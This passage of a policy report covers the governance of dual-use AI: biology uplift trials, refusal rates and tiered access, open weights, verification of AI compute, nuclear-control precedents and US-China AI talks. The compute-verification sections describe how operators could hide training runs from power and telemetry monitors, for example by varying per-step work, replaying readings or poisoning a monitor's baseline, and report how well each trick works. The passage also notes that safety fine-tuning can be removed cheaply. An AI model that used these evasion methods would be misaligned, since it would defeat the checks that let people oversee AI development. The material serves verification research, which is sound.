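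The chat records help explain why models that beat experts in written biology tests gave beginners so little help. The models often recommended wrong DNA sequences and reagents, and beginners couldn't recognise the mistakes. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, and a video can show how to handle cells in a way that text doesn't.

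The trial is good evidence against the claim that access to a mid-2025 chatbot would enable most beginners to make viruses. It is weaker evidence about later models or skilled users, and the researchers warn against using it as a worst-case estimate. Participants also didn't have to deal with some difficulties, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. Anthropic's decision to treat its 2026 models as CB-1 doesn't contradict the result, since those models are newer and the rating is a precaution.

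### Refusals and vetted users

Developers can train a model to refuse dangerous requests and add separate filters that check its inputs and outputs. On OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick a model into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. If attempts were independent, someone who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of getting past Astra's refusals at least once. The real figure should be lower, because many attempts fail for the same reason and OpenAI's filters and account monitoring provide further protection.

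Stricter filters block more attackers but also more honest users. Suppose that 100 out of every million cybersecurity requests come from attackers, and that a filter blocks 90% of these and 1% of the rest. It will block 90 attackers' requests and 9,999 legitimate ones, so over 99% of the requests it blocks will be legitimate. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that Astra's safeguards could block even work unrelated to cybersecurity.

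Tiered access reduces this drawback by giving vetted users a less restricted version. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, while Mythos is available only through a security product and programmes for trusted users in cybersecurity and the life sciences. OpenAI first gave a small group of testers access to Astra's advanced cyber abilities, and planned to extend access to other defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. It also applies stricter refusals to accounts it considers high-risk.

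Vetting has the same weakness as checking the buyer of an export. It can confirm that someone works for a hospital's security team, but not what that person will do next year or whether someone has stolen the account. Unlike the exporter of a machine tool, the developer can watch how customers use the model and cut them off. The developer also decides which defenders get the strongest tools, and a small foreign hospital may find it harder to qualify than a large American bank.

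### Should developers publish the weights?

All of these controls depend on the developer keeping the weights private. Anyone can download, run and change the weights of an open-weight model. Its developer can't see who is using it, update its filters on other people's computers or take it back. Training it to refuse harmful requests gives limited protection. In 2023 Simon Lermen and colleagues removed nearly all the refusals from Meta's largest Llama 2 chat model by fine-tuning it for less than $200.

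Withholding a model's weights limits access to it only if nobody steals them. Belfield cites a 2024 assessment by the research organisation RAND that no AI company was yet likely to stop organised cybercriminals from doing so. Closed models are now better protected, and OpenAI encrypts saved copies of Astra, but outsiders can't easily judge how well these measures would work against a foreign intelligence service.

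Open weights also have benefits. Independent researchers can study the model instead of relying on its developer's account. Hospitals and governments can run it without sending private data to another company, and nobody can withdraw it for commercial or political reasons. Small companies can build on it cheaply, and defenders can use it without a company's filter blocking their work.

Much of the dispute is about marginal risk, the harm that publishing the weights makes possible beyond what people could already do with search engines, closed models and earlier open ones. In a 2024 report, NTIA found too little evidence either to restrict open weights then or to rule out ever restricting them. It recommended that the government keep monitoring the risk, and warned that a ban would prevent researchers from gathering evidence. That was a reasonable reading of the evidence then, but it predates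 models that can take over a simulated company network.

Withholding an ability keeps it from the public only until open models catch up with closed ones. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. It also found a seven-month lag for Chinese models, which include many of the strongest open ones. If either lag held for hacking, then between December 2026 and April 2027 open models would match what Astra could do at its release. Both estimates are about a year old and measure general ability, so the lag for hacking could be longer or shorter.

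A few months' lead is more useful in cybersecurity than in biology. Software companies can use the closed model to find and repair flaws before attackers have anything comparable, and OpenAI was telling the software's maintainers about the two flaws that Astra discovered. Many organisations install repairs late, so some would still be exposed. In biology, a few months is too short to stockpile new vaccines or improve ventilation in public buildings. The case for withholding weights is therefore stronger for a model that gives substantial help with biological weapons, even though there is less direct evidence that models do this than that they help with hacking.

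Developers can reduce the conflict by removing dangerous material before training. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues filtered texts about biological threats out of a small model's training data. This did little harm to the model's other abilities, and the model resisted later attempts to teach it the subject through 300 million tokens of fine-tuning. But it could still use dangerous information in the prompt. Filtering is also less promising for hacking, because a model that is good at writing and repairing software will have learned much of what an attacker needs.

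## Can it be verified how AI computing power is used?

Developers can test a model only once it exists, so a government that wants to detect a forbidden training run before it finishes has to monitor the chips. But chips used to answer customers' questions one week can be used to train a new model the next, often without anyone touching the hardware. A large data centre could therefore be used for training, whatever its owner bought it for.

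### From chips to training days

The time needed to train a model comes from a division much like the one for breakout time:

training time = training compute ÷ (number of chips × useful operations per chip per second)

Nvidia's H100 can do at most about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations a second. During training, chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for one another, so a reasonable estimate of useful work is 40% of that, or 4 × 10¹⁴. A data centre with 100,000 of these chips does 4 × 10¹⁹ useful operations a second. It would reach 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold in the Californian and New York laws, in about 29 days, and would pass the European threshold of 10²⁵ in about three.

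| H100-class chips and share of top speed | Time to 10²⁵ FLOP | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 at 40% | 289 days | 7.9 years |
| 10,000 at 40% | 29 days | 289 days |
| 100,000 at 20% | 5.8 days | 58 days |
| 100,000 at 40% | 2.9 days | 29 days |
| 1,000,000 at 40% | 7 hours | 2.9 days |

The owner also needs data, software and engineers, which an AI company already has. Chips installed to serve customers may have slower connections to one another, which would lower the useful share. The owner would also have to take chips away from customers, but a company with a million chips could divert a tenth of them and still finish in 29 days.

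Developers save copies of a model as training proceeds, so if inspectors don't stop a training run until day 20, the operator may keep a usable model, though a weaker one than planned.

### Why a fixed limit weakens

If better training methods cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year, an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take a ninth of that, or 1.1 × 10²⁵, in two years. The data centre with 100,000 chips could then finish the training in about three days, and one with 11,000 chips could do it in 29. After four years, 1,200 chips could do it in 29 days. The rate is an assumption, and progress could slow.

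As training methods improve, a treaty limit of 10²⁶ FLOP would permit much more capable models in two years than it would now. Negotiators could lower the limit to compensate, but each reduction would bring more sites under the treaty, and the added sites would be smaller and harder to find. A violator could also reach 10²⁶ FLOP with only about 8,000 of today's chips by running them for a year.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international control of AI. Four of them would ban training above limits that range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. The strictest is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025), a draft treaty that would gather nearly all AI chips into monitored sites. Monitoring would start at the equivalent of 16 H100s, which would need about five years to perform 10²⁴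 FLOP. This low threshold leaves a margin for better methods and for small clusters working together, though it looks excessive today.

### Seven kinds of check

According to Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, inspectors have to both confirm that an operator's declared work is what the operator claims and rule out undeclared work in known or hidden data centres. No single check does all of this well.

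| Check | What it can show | What it exposes | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Who owns each chip and where it should be | The size of each owner's computing stock | Feasible, but no international registry exists |
| On-site inspection | Whether the listed chips are present | The site's layout and security | Possible at once, with permission |
| Power monitoring | Whether chips are probably training a model | How busy the chips are | Tested on single chips and in simulation |
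| Network taps | Whether traffic matches the operator's records | Little until inspectors ask for samples | Designed but not built |
| Sampled re-computation | Whether a declared step gives the recorded result | Data, code and weights, unless a trusted site does the work | Works for inference and fairly small training runs |
| On-chip mechanisms | What a chip ran, or roughly where it is | Potentially everything the chip does | Mostly research, though rough location checks are close |
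| Whistleblowers | Any violation that staff know about | Whatever the informant reveals | Available now, with uncertain results |

### Finding the chips

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend following chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres. Belfield proposes giving each advanced chip a unique identity in a registry, recording every change of owner, and auditing owners at random. Inspectors could visit the sites, count the chips and install cameras to show that none leave, and all of these measures are possible with existing technology.

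The registry would be incomplete at first. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and could trace 15.7 million of them to their owners. It had located the data centres holding 15% of the total, though it was looking only for the largest sites. Koopmanschap and Barten think a more thorough search would trace many of the other 4.5 million chips but leave about a million unaccounted for. A tenth of those could complete the 29-day run if they were in one place and as fast as H100s.

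Satellites can help find large sites. A cluster of 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. In a small sample, one researcher's system for recognising data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four below. A cluster of 1,000 chips can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre shipping container. Intelligence agencies may do better, but the earlier arithmetic suggests that two years of threefold gains would shrink a 29-day violation to about the size at which this method begins to fail.

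### Reading the power supply

In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together, then pause to exchange results, about once a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a detector that looks for this rhythm in readings from a meter on the data centre's power supply. In simulations, it recognised at least 96% of undisguised runs from five minutes of readings, with a 1% false-alarm rate.

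Kimpson and colleagues then tried eight ways of hiding the rhythm. Only one defeated the detector, by greatly varying the amount of work in each step. It hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a whole day the detector still caught at least 87% of such runs. In small-scale training, the disguise also increased the compute needed for an equally good model by 93% to 267%, which would stretch a 29-day run to between 56 and 106 days. The detector hasn't been tested on a real data centre, and other loads with a similar cycle also set it off.

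Sensors closer to the chip have been easier to test on real hardware. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a coil around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. Their software used five-second recordings to distinguish training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were new to it. The clearest sign of training was a brief drop in power when the chip updated the model's parameters.

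Gargiulo and Kulp also disguised the training in four ways, each of which slowed it by 28% to 69%. The software detected three of the disguises at least 99% of the time after being trained on examples of the others. The fourth, which was the hardest to detect, mixed ordinary inference with short bursts of training that changed only a small add-on to the model. The software detected it 48% to 88% of the time, depending on the model. Adding a rule that looked for the drop in power raised this to at least 98%.

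Nvidia's chips already report their own power use and activity. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used these readings to identify training with 98.2% accuracy on nine types of chip. But software under the operator's control collects the readings, so the operator could replay some recorded during permitted work. An inspector could avoid this problem by taking readings with their own coil, but that would require physical access and probably continuous supervision of the site.

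A different approach is to learn what permitted work looks like and raise an alarm at anything else. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested this on one H200. The monitor caught all 188 stretches of training hidden among ordinary inference, typically within three seconds. However, an operator could undermine it by secretly training while the inspector recorded the permitted work. In one test, adding 90 seconds of training to about 28 minutes of the recordings used to set the alarm level made the monitor miss one kind of hidden training completely. The monitor gave no sign of the fault, and testing it with undisguised training did not reveal the problem.

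False alarms would also multiply in a full-size data centre. Kimpson's monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, separate monitors on 100,000 chips would raise more than 11,000 an hour. A large run needs thousands of chips at once, so inspectors could ignore isolated alarms, but only if false alarms don't also come in groups.

Even a perfect detector of training would not show whether the training was legal. A company allowed to train small models will produce the same pattern of activity as one training a forbidden model, so inspectors would also need to know how long the run lasts and how many chips it uses. Training in which a model makes many attempts at a task would probably also look partly like inference.

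### Repeating a sample of the work

An inspector can check a short stretch of a training run more easily than the whole run. If the operator has recorded the parameters at the start of the stretch and the data used, another computer can repeat those few steps and should get the same result, apart from small rounding differences. Repeating the whole run is expensive, and *SciCheck* (2026) points out that even two honest runs end with different parameters if they start from different random points.

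Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, built a system to check claims in research papers. It records a compact fingerprint of the model at every training step, links the records so that nobody can change one later without detection, and replays randomly chosen steps. On a model with two billion parameters, it increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%. Frontier models are far larger, and a government has more ways to cheat than an academic. Cryptographic proofs could show that training was honest without revealing its details, but *OVIG* (2026), another proposal for sampled checks, describes them as still too costly for routine large-scale use.

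Verification methods are more developed for inference. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) reproduced a model's internal calculations exactly, including rounding errors, in software that imitates several types of Nvidia chip. The operator has to record details such as the software version and how many requests the chip handled together. Exact agreement is useful because an operator can otherwise pass off small changes, including hidden messages, as rounding errors. The method doesn't work for a few software routines that add numbers in an unpredictable order.

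These checks confirm declared work but don't show what else the chips did. Scher and Thiergart would add nuclear-style accounting, which compares verified work with the total chip-hours available. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 69 million chip-hours at the speed used above. A data centre with 100,000 chips has 876 million chip-hours a year, so inspectors would have to account for at least 92% of those hours to rule out such a run. With a million chips, they would need to account for 99.2%, or 99.9% if the limit fell ninefold. Nuclear inspectors have the same difficulty with measurement error at reprocessing plants.

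An operator can also exaggerate how long permitted work takes. If it claims that its chips run at 30% of top speed when they actually run at 40%, a quarter of their time is free for other work. At the site with 100,000 chips, that is 219 million chip-hours a year, enough for three forbidden runs. Baker and colleagues list estimating the speed a job can achieve as an unsolved research problem.

### Taps and tamper-proof chips

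Another option is to watch what leaves the building. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, designed a device for the cables between a data centre and the outside world. It would send inspectors a fingerprint of all traffic while the operator kept the traffic itself. Inspectors could later pick some fingerprints and demand the matching data, for a secure facility to check without showing it to them. The chance of finding a false record is:

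chance of detection = 1 − (1 − share of records that are false)^(number checked)

If one record in 1,000 is false, checking 3,200 at random gives a 96% chance of finding at least one false record, however many records there are. But the device is only meant to stop an operator from sending out the results of hidden work, not to prevent the work itself. It also depends on guards, because a model with a trillion parameters takes up about two terabytes, so someone could carry it out on a pocket-sized drive.

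A cruder measure is to slow the connections between chips. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast links inside each group and very slow links to the rest. The slow links would easily carry text for customers, but not the much larger updates that chips exchange during training. Inspectors wouldn't need to see the operator's code, and existing equipment would need only small changes. But an operator that also trains large models legally could hardly accept slow links across the whole site.

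Chips could eventually report where they are and how they are used, and rough location checks are the closest to being ready. A server sends the chip a question and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within ten milliseconds can't have come from more than 1,500 kilometres away. However, someone who extracted the chip's secret key could reply from elsewhere. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) surveys 20 mechanisms and finds that those most needed for a treaty, such as tamper-proof meters that count a chip's operations, still require research. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) also notes that current chips provide few measurements that an outsider can trust.

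Rival governments would also have to trust the mechanism. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest that each bloc could supply its own security processor, and the device would shut down if the processors disagreed. They also propose examining one in every 1,000 finished devices. This would have a 63% chance of catching at least one altered device if someone had tampered with 1,000, but only a 1% chance if they had tampered with ten. A large secret training run would need many altered chips, but stealing a model might take only one. Older chips without the mechanism would need separate supervision.

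### People who know

A large secret computing run needs engineers, and any of them might talk. Pasechnik's defection revealed more about the Soviet biological programme than years of watching from outside had. Baker and colleagues rate whistleblower schemes as simple and ready to use, but they can't say how well the schemes would work, because that depends on how many people know and how loyal they are. A run of a few weeks by a small team would be harder to expose this way than a weapons programme with tens of thousands of employees. Staff in a country that imprisons informants would also need a safe way to report, and possibly a way to leave the country.

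### Is a chip like a centrifuge?

Many ideas about AI verification come from nuclear safeguards. The comparison is strongest for the supply chain. The Dutch company ASML alone makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, TSMC makes nearly all of those chips, and three companies make the high-bandwidth memory. Belfield finds that each dual-use item controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have one to three. A secret factory for advanced chips is currently much less plausible than a secret enrichment plant.

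The number of large sites isn't an obstacle either. The IAEA monitors over 700 declared nuclear facilities, according to Scher and colleagues, and a 2023 estimate cited by Koopmanschap and Barten puts the number of data centres above 10 megawatts between 335 and 1,325. There are probably more now. But the same estimate gives 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above 0.1 megawatts, far more than any existing inspectorate could visit regularly.

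The comparison with nuclear safeguards is weaker for verifying how chips are used inside a data center. Nuclear inspectors check for missing uranium, but a chip that spends a month on a forbidden computation is still in its rack afterwards, in the same condition. An unbroken seal proves only that nobody moved the chip. The evidence of misuse is in the records of how the operator used it, and falsifying those records is much easier than hiding the loss of a drum of uranium.

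Inspectors who find diverted uranium can take it back, but a trained model is a file that its owner can copy to another country in an afternoon. Controlling chips wouldn't recover the model, but it would limit how widely the owner could use it, because running many copies still takes many chips.

Distributed training makes verification harder. Scher and Thiergart warn that several sites with around 5,000 chips each could jointly carry out one large training run. Twenty of them would match the data centre with 100,000 chips, apart from time lost to slower connections, and each would draw only about five megawatts. Small enrichment plants can also share a job, but they have to move radioactive gas between sites, while data centres need only an internet connection.

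Chips are easier to regulate than uranium in one respect, because they become outdated, while highly enriched uranium from the 1970s can still be used in a bomb. Nvidia's A100, introduced in 2020, is less than a third as fast as the newer H100. A registry that covered only new chips would therefore include most of the world's AI computing power within several years.

### Where AI computing power falls

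The answer depends on what a treaty would limit. A large AI data centre is fairly easy to tell apart from other buildings, so verifying an agreement on how many chips each country has, or where the largest clusters are, would need only moderate intrusion.

An agreement on what the chips may do is much harder to verify. Permitted and forbidden work are hard to tell apart on all four of the earlier tests for distinguishability: the hardware looks the same, developers build both kinds of model in much the same way, both run in the same data halls, and switching between them can take only hours. Power sensors help by detecting training, but they don't show which model is being trained or what it will be able to do.

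Civilian and military uses of AI computing power are highly integrated. Banks, hospitals, scientists and armed forces all use the same kinds of chip, often through the same cloud companies, and Cankaya and colleagues consider computing power much more dual-use than nuclear material. An inspector with full access could learn customers' secrets, copy a model worth billions of dollars or find out what the armed forces use AI for. Rules on the use of AI computing power therefore need inspections so intrusive that governments won't accept them, which for now puts these rules in the "dead zone" where Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall.

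That position could change, because much of the research described here is aimed at reducing what an inspection exposes. Like the sensor at the missile factory, a power meter reveals much less than a full visit would. If power monitoring and sampled re-computation worked at full scale against a determined government, rules on very large training runs might become about as verifiable as nuclear safeguards. Nobody has yet shown that these methods work under those conditions, and a falling compute threshold would keep making verification harder.

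### Talks between the United States and China

Without a way to check, each government has reason to fear that a rival would cheat. Cankaya and colleagues quote the American vice-president, JD Vance, who said in 2025 that he didn't know whether the United States should pause dangerous AI development, partly because China might not pause.

*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI during Xi Jinping's state visit in September 2026. The two governments' statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical, except that the White House uses "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI, and the Chinese government uses "AI". The dialogue is for exchanging views on risks and benefits, and a separate channel is for reporting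 incidents. Inspectors would have nothing to verify under either arrangement because neither limits training.

The incident channel also depends on each government knowing what its own companies have done. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, says both countries would first have to make AI companies report serious incidents to their own governments, then agree on which ones to share. He thinks a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country. Chris McGuire, a former American national security official, told a panel that the summit's limited results may be close to the most that US-China relations can support.

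According to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state media outlet Sputnik, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said in November that he expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Sharing methods doesn't require either side to prove that it uses them. If the two governments later wanted to test each other's models, they would need to establish that the model being tested was the one in use, which Scher and Thiergart count among the main difficulties.

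According to Bessent, Trump and Xi agreed when they met in China later that month that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. Even a written promise would be hard to check, since the outside of a weapon doesn't show whether an officer approved its target.

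At the APEC summit in Shenzhen, Trump also opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. That leaves room for warnings and shared test methods, but hardly for foreign inspectors in American data centres. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that most of the technical checks would need years of further work. If either government changed its mind soon, a treaty would have to rely mainly on inspectors who count chips and on employees willing to report violations by their own side.

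## What can be done short of a ban?

A government that can't verify a ban, or can't persuade others to accept one, can still reduce the danger from a dual-use capability. It can make conversion slower or easier to see, weaken the motive for it, or limit the damage if it happens. The oldest serious proposal of this kind was to end national control of the dangerous work.

### The plan of 1946

In January 1946 the American secretary of state asked a committee under Dean Acheson to study the control of atomic energy. The committee appointed five consultants, chaired by David Lilienthal. The consultants first tried to design an inspection system, but decided that inspection alone couldn't work (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*).

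Their reasons were partly practical. Peaceful and military programmes share most of the same steps, so inspectors would be looking for a bad purpose behind lawful work. One enrichment plant of the kind then in use would need about 300 inspectors. They would have to know the technology as well as the operators did, but few good scientists would want a job policing other people. Rival governments would also suspect one another of cheating, which would give each a reason to start a secret programme.

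The 1946 Acheson–Lilienthal Report proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. The authority would control the world's uranium and thorium, run all enrichment plants and plutonium-producing reactors, and do all research on atomic explosives. Countries could do safer work under licence, such as making medical tracers or running power reactors on fuel leased from the authority.

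This would have banned unauthorised activities and materials regardless of their purpose. An inspector who found an unauthorised uranium mine wouldn't have needed to ask what the ore was for, because "the mere fact of their mining or possessing it becomes illegal". The warning would also have come early, since the consultants thought that a country diverting fuel from a licensed power reactor might need two or three years to make a few weapons.

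The authority could not have defended its plants against the country where they stood. The plan was therefore to spread plants and stockpiles among countries, so that if one government seized those on its territory, others would have similar ones on theirs. But if the system had collapsed, this would have left several countries with a short conversion time at once.

The estimate of two or three years also relied on "denaturing" the fuel, which means mixing in material that makes it unfit for bombs. Uranium-235 can be denatured by diluting it with uranium-238, but the method works much less well for plutonium. In 1962 the United States successfully tested a bomb made from what it called reactor-grade plutonium.

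### Why the plan failed

The financier Bernard Baruch presented a modified version to the UN in June 1946. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, he added set penalties for violations and a rule that no country could use its veto to escape them. The Soviet Union insisted on keeping its veto and wanted to ban the bomb first. In December, ten of the twelve members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for Baruch's proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet veto in the Security Council then blocked the plan, which was dead by early 1947, according to the US Department of Energy.

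The order of the steps in the Baruch Plan, which Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) highlight in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, was probably a bigger obstacle than the veto. A survey of Soviet uranium would come early, and the United States would hand over its bombs last. If the plan broke down in between, the Americans would know where the Soviet mines were and still have their bombs. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, complained that the Soviet Union had only two cards, secrecy about its research and secrecy about its uranium, and that Washington was asking to see both before deciding whether to continue the game.

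Neither government wanted the agreement very much. Many American officials thought their monopoly would last for years and give them diplomatic leverage. In August 1945, Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb. He approved a public proposal for international inspection in November 1946, after his foreign minister reported that the Americans were attacking the Soviet position for omitting inspection, according to cables described in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. Andrei Gromyko, who led the Soviet side in the commission, said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that better policymaking would probably not have saved the plan.

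A French adviser at the talks wrote in the IAEA Bulletin (1986) that the Soviet Union's 1947 proposal closely resembled the later NPT. The world ended up with roughly the system that Lilienthal's consultants had rejected, in which countries own their plants and inspectors check them. It has worked better than the consultants expected, since most states able to make bomb material have not built a bomb. But Iraq's undeclared programme before 1991 was the kind of evasion they had predicted.

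### Urenco and the fuel bank

Urenco is the best-known partial successor to the 1946 plan. Germany, the Netherlands and Britain set it up by treaty to enrich uranium together. Businesspeople run the company, and a committee of the three governments oversees the technology. The IAEA's *Multilateral Approaches to the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2005), a study by experts from 26 countries, treats Urenco as evidence that shared ownership can work. A government that wanted to misuse a jointly run plant would have to hide the work from its partners' staff or expel them.

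Sharing a technology also gives more people access to it. Khan stole Urenco's centrifuge technology for Pakistan, and Hibbs and Rengifo (2013) note that Iraqi agents also stole it for a secret weapons programme. Joint ownership does not lengthen the time needed to convert a plant to weapons use, because the centrifuges are the same whoever owns them. The 2005 experts warned that a host country could expel the foreign staff, leave the NPT and run the plant alone. This risk was a difficulty in 2025, when American and Iranian negotiators discussed a regional enrichment consortium, because Iran wanted the plant on its own soil.

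Fuel guarantees are meant to weaken states' motive for building their own enrichment plants. The IAEA owns a bank of 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium hexafluoride in Kazakhstan for member states whose supply fails in exceptional circumstances. It contains about 61 tonnes of uranium, roughly three years' fuel for one large reactor. NucNet reports that Russia keeps a similar reserve at Angarsk and that Britain guarantees enrichment services.

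No country had asked for the reserve since the bank opened in December 2019, according to its host plant, quoted in The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel*. The reserve is a last resort and the ordinary market works well, so the lack of requests doesn't mean the bank has failed. The IAEA study mentions a power station in Finland that, within two years, bought uranium mined in seven countries. However, a guarantee can satisfy only a government that worries about fuel, not one that wants prestige or the option of a bomb. Iran has also cited its experience with a foreign supplier as a reason to rely on its own plants. It invested in Eurodif, a French-led enrichment company, in the 1970s but never received the uranium it expected after its revolution.

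### Joint AI projects

Belfield proposes that the United States and its allies train frontier AI models together, in partnership with companies, at highly secure sites. The project would begin with a pilot, later absorb the companies' separate efforts, and seek agreements with adversaries only at the end. Access to advanced chips would be the main incentive to join. He estimates that by 2030 the largest training runs could require hundreds of billions of dollars in investment, which few companies or governments could afford alone.

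A project like this would leave fewer places from which someone could steal a model, and partners could watch one another. But it would leave out China, at least at first, so it would resemble the wartime Manhattan Project, which Britain and Canada joined, more than the 1946 authority. The rivalry that Lilienthal's consultants thought made inspection unworkable would continue.

Including China from the start would bring back the argument about stages, because whoever was ahead would want to share its best model last. A partner could also copy the model's weights and leave. Spreading data centres among countries would balance their computing power, but not their access to stolen weights. Belfield acknowledges that his proposals would be much less compelling if better algorithms or distributed training made huge sites unnecessary, and training methods have been improving quickly.

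### A ban on one visible act

On 18 April 2022 the United States promised to stop destroying satellites in tests of missiles launched from the Earth. It was the first country to do so, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2022). Russia had carried out such a test five months earlier, creating more than 1,800 pieces of debris large enough to track.

Other countries can verify the U.S. promise not to conduct destructive anti-satellite (ASAT) missile tests without inspectors, even though Vaynman and Volpe's theory puts space systems among the hardest technologies to inspect. They can see the debris from a test and usually the launch. The State Department called the promise "verifiable and attributable by many parties", as quoted in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Commits to ASAT Ban* (2022).

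By January 2025, 37 countries had joined the United States in pledging not to carry out destructive tests of direct-ascent anti-satellite missiles, according to Secure World Foundation's *Continuing the Destructive DA-ASAT Missile Test Moratorium* (2025). They include Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea. A UN resolution of 7 December 2022 called on every country to make the same pledge. According to SpaceNews (2023), it passed by 155 votes to nine, with China and Russia against and India among nine abstentions. Of the four countries that have carried out these tests, only the United States has renounced them. Neither the pledge nor the resolution is legally binding.

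The rule also doesn't ban the weapons themselves. A country may build anti-satellite missiles, test them against an empty point in space, and use them in a war. It may also jam or hack satellites, or approach them with other satellites. In 2008 the United States shot down one of its own failing satellites with a modified missile-defence interceptor, and it kept such interceptors when it made its pledge. The rule restrains newcomers only modestly, by leaving them less sure that a missile they have never tested against a real satellite would work.

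The Secure World Foundation also thinks these missiles have little military value, since everyone can see who fired one and the debris threatens the attacker's satellites too. The Americans therefore gave up something they hardly needed. It is difficult to tell whether the pledges have changed behaviour, because there were only 16 destructive tests between 1968 and April 2022. If tests came at random at that rate, a three-year period would have about a 41% chance of containing none.

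### South Africa and Iraq

Sometimes a holder itself tries to reassure others. South Africa built six nuclear bombs in secret, then dismantled them before joining the NPT in July 1991. President F. W. de Klerk first admitted in March 1993 that the bombs had existed. His government then let IAEA inspectors visit sites they asked to see, interview staff and study the enrichment plant's operating records. The inspectors also watched workers make the test shafts in the Kalahari desert unusable.

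The inspectors used the records to estimate how much highly enriched uranium the plant could have made, and found the result consistent with what South Africa had declared. They could not rule out a small discrepancy, and officials had already destroyed the bomb designs. South Africa also kept the uranium, under safeguards, so it retained some latency after giving up its weapons. The IAEA did not reach its broader conclusion about the country until 2010.

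In November 2002 the UN Security Council gave Iraq 30 days to account for its weapons programmes. Iraq delivered about 12,000 pages, which left old questions about its chemical and biological stocks unanswered. It later dug up fragments of bombs it had destroyed in 1991 and offered the names of people who had taken part. The fragments could show that Iraq had destroyed some bombs, but not how many it had owned. On 7 March 2003, 13 days before the invasion began, the chief UN weapons inspector, Hans Blix, said the remaining work would take months.

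South Africa and Iraq differed in more than openness. South Africa could show inspectors the uranium from its bombs, whereas Iraq had to prove that it had nothing left, after years of deception and with poor records of what it had destroyed. South Africa's motives had also visibly changed as the Cold War and apartheid were ending, and nobody was preparing to invade it. The comparison shows that good records make innocence easier to establish, but not that a cooperative government will always be believed.

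### Who should carry the burden of proof?

The answer should depend on what the accuser wants to do. Acting on a suspicion is worthwhile, on average, only if the chance that the holder is guilty exceeds:

harm to an innocent holder and others ÷ (that harm + net harm prevented if the holder is guilty)

The table uses invented numbers for three measures. The last column repeats the calculation for a capability ten times as destructive.

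| Measure | Harm if the holder is innocent | Harm prevented if guilty | Probability needed | If ten times more destructive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand records and inspections | 1 | 100 | 1% | 0.1% |
| Cut off supplies | 20 | 200 | 9% | 1% |
| Attack the plant | 500 | 500 | 50% | 9% |

Even very weak evidence can justify requiring a holder to explain itself, because an honest holder loses little by doing so. The Chemical Weapons Convention works this way when a stock of chemicals looks too large for its stated use. The duty to explain should start where converting a capability into a weapon could cause mass casualties faster than others could respond. It should include keeping records and destroying weapons in front of witnesses, because a holder that hasn't done so may later be asked for proof it can't provide.

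The last row is dangerous to apply literally. A government that imagines a large enough disaster can use the formula to justify attacking almost anyone, and the intelligence failure over Iraq showed that an estimate of guilt can be badly wrong even when many specialists share it. Attacks also have harmful effects that are easy to leave out, such as the loss of inspections in Iran. The accuser should therefore still bear the burden of proof for using force, even when the possible harm is very large.

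### Threatened sabotage

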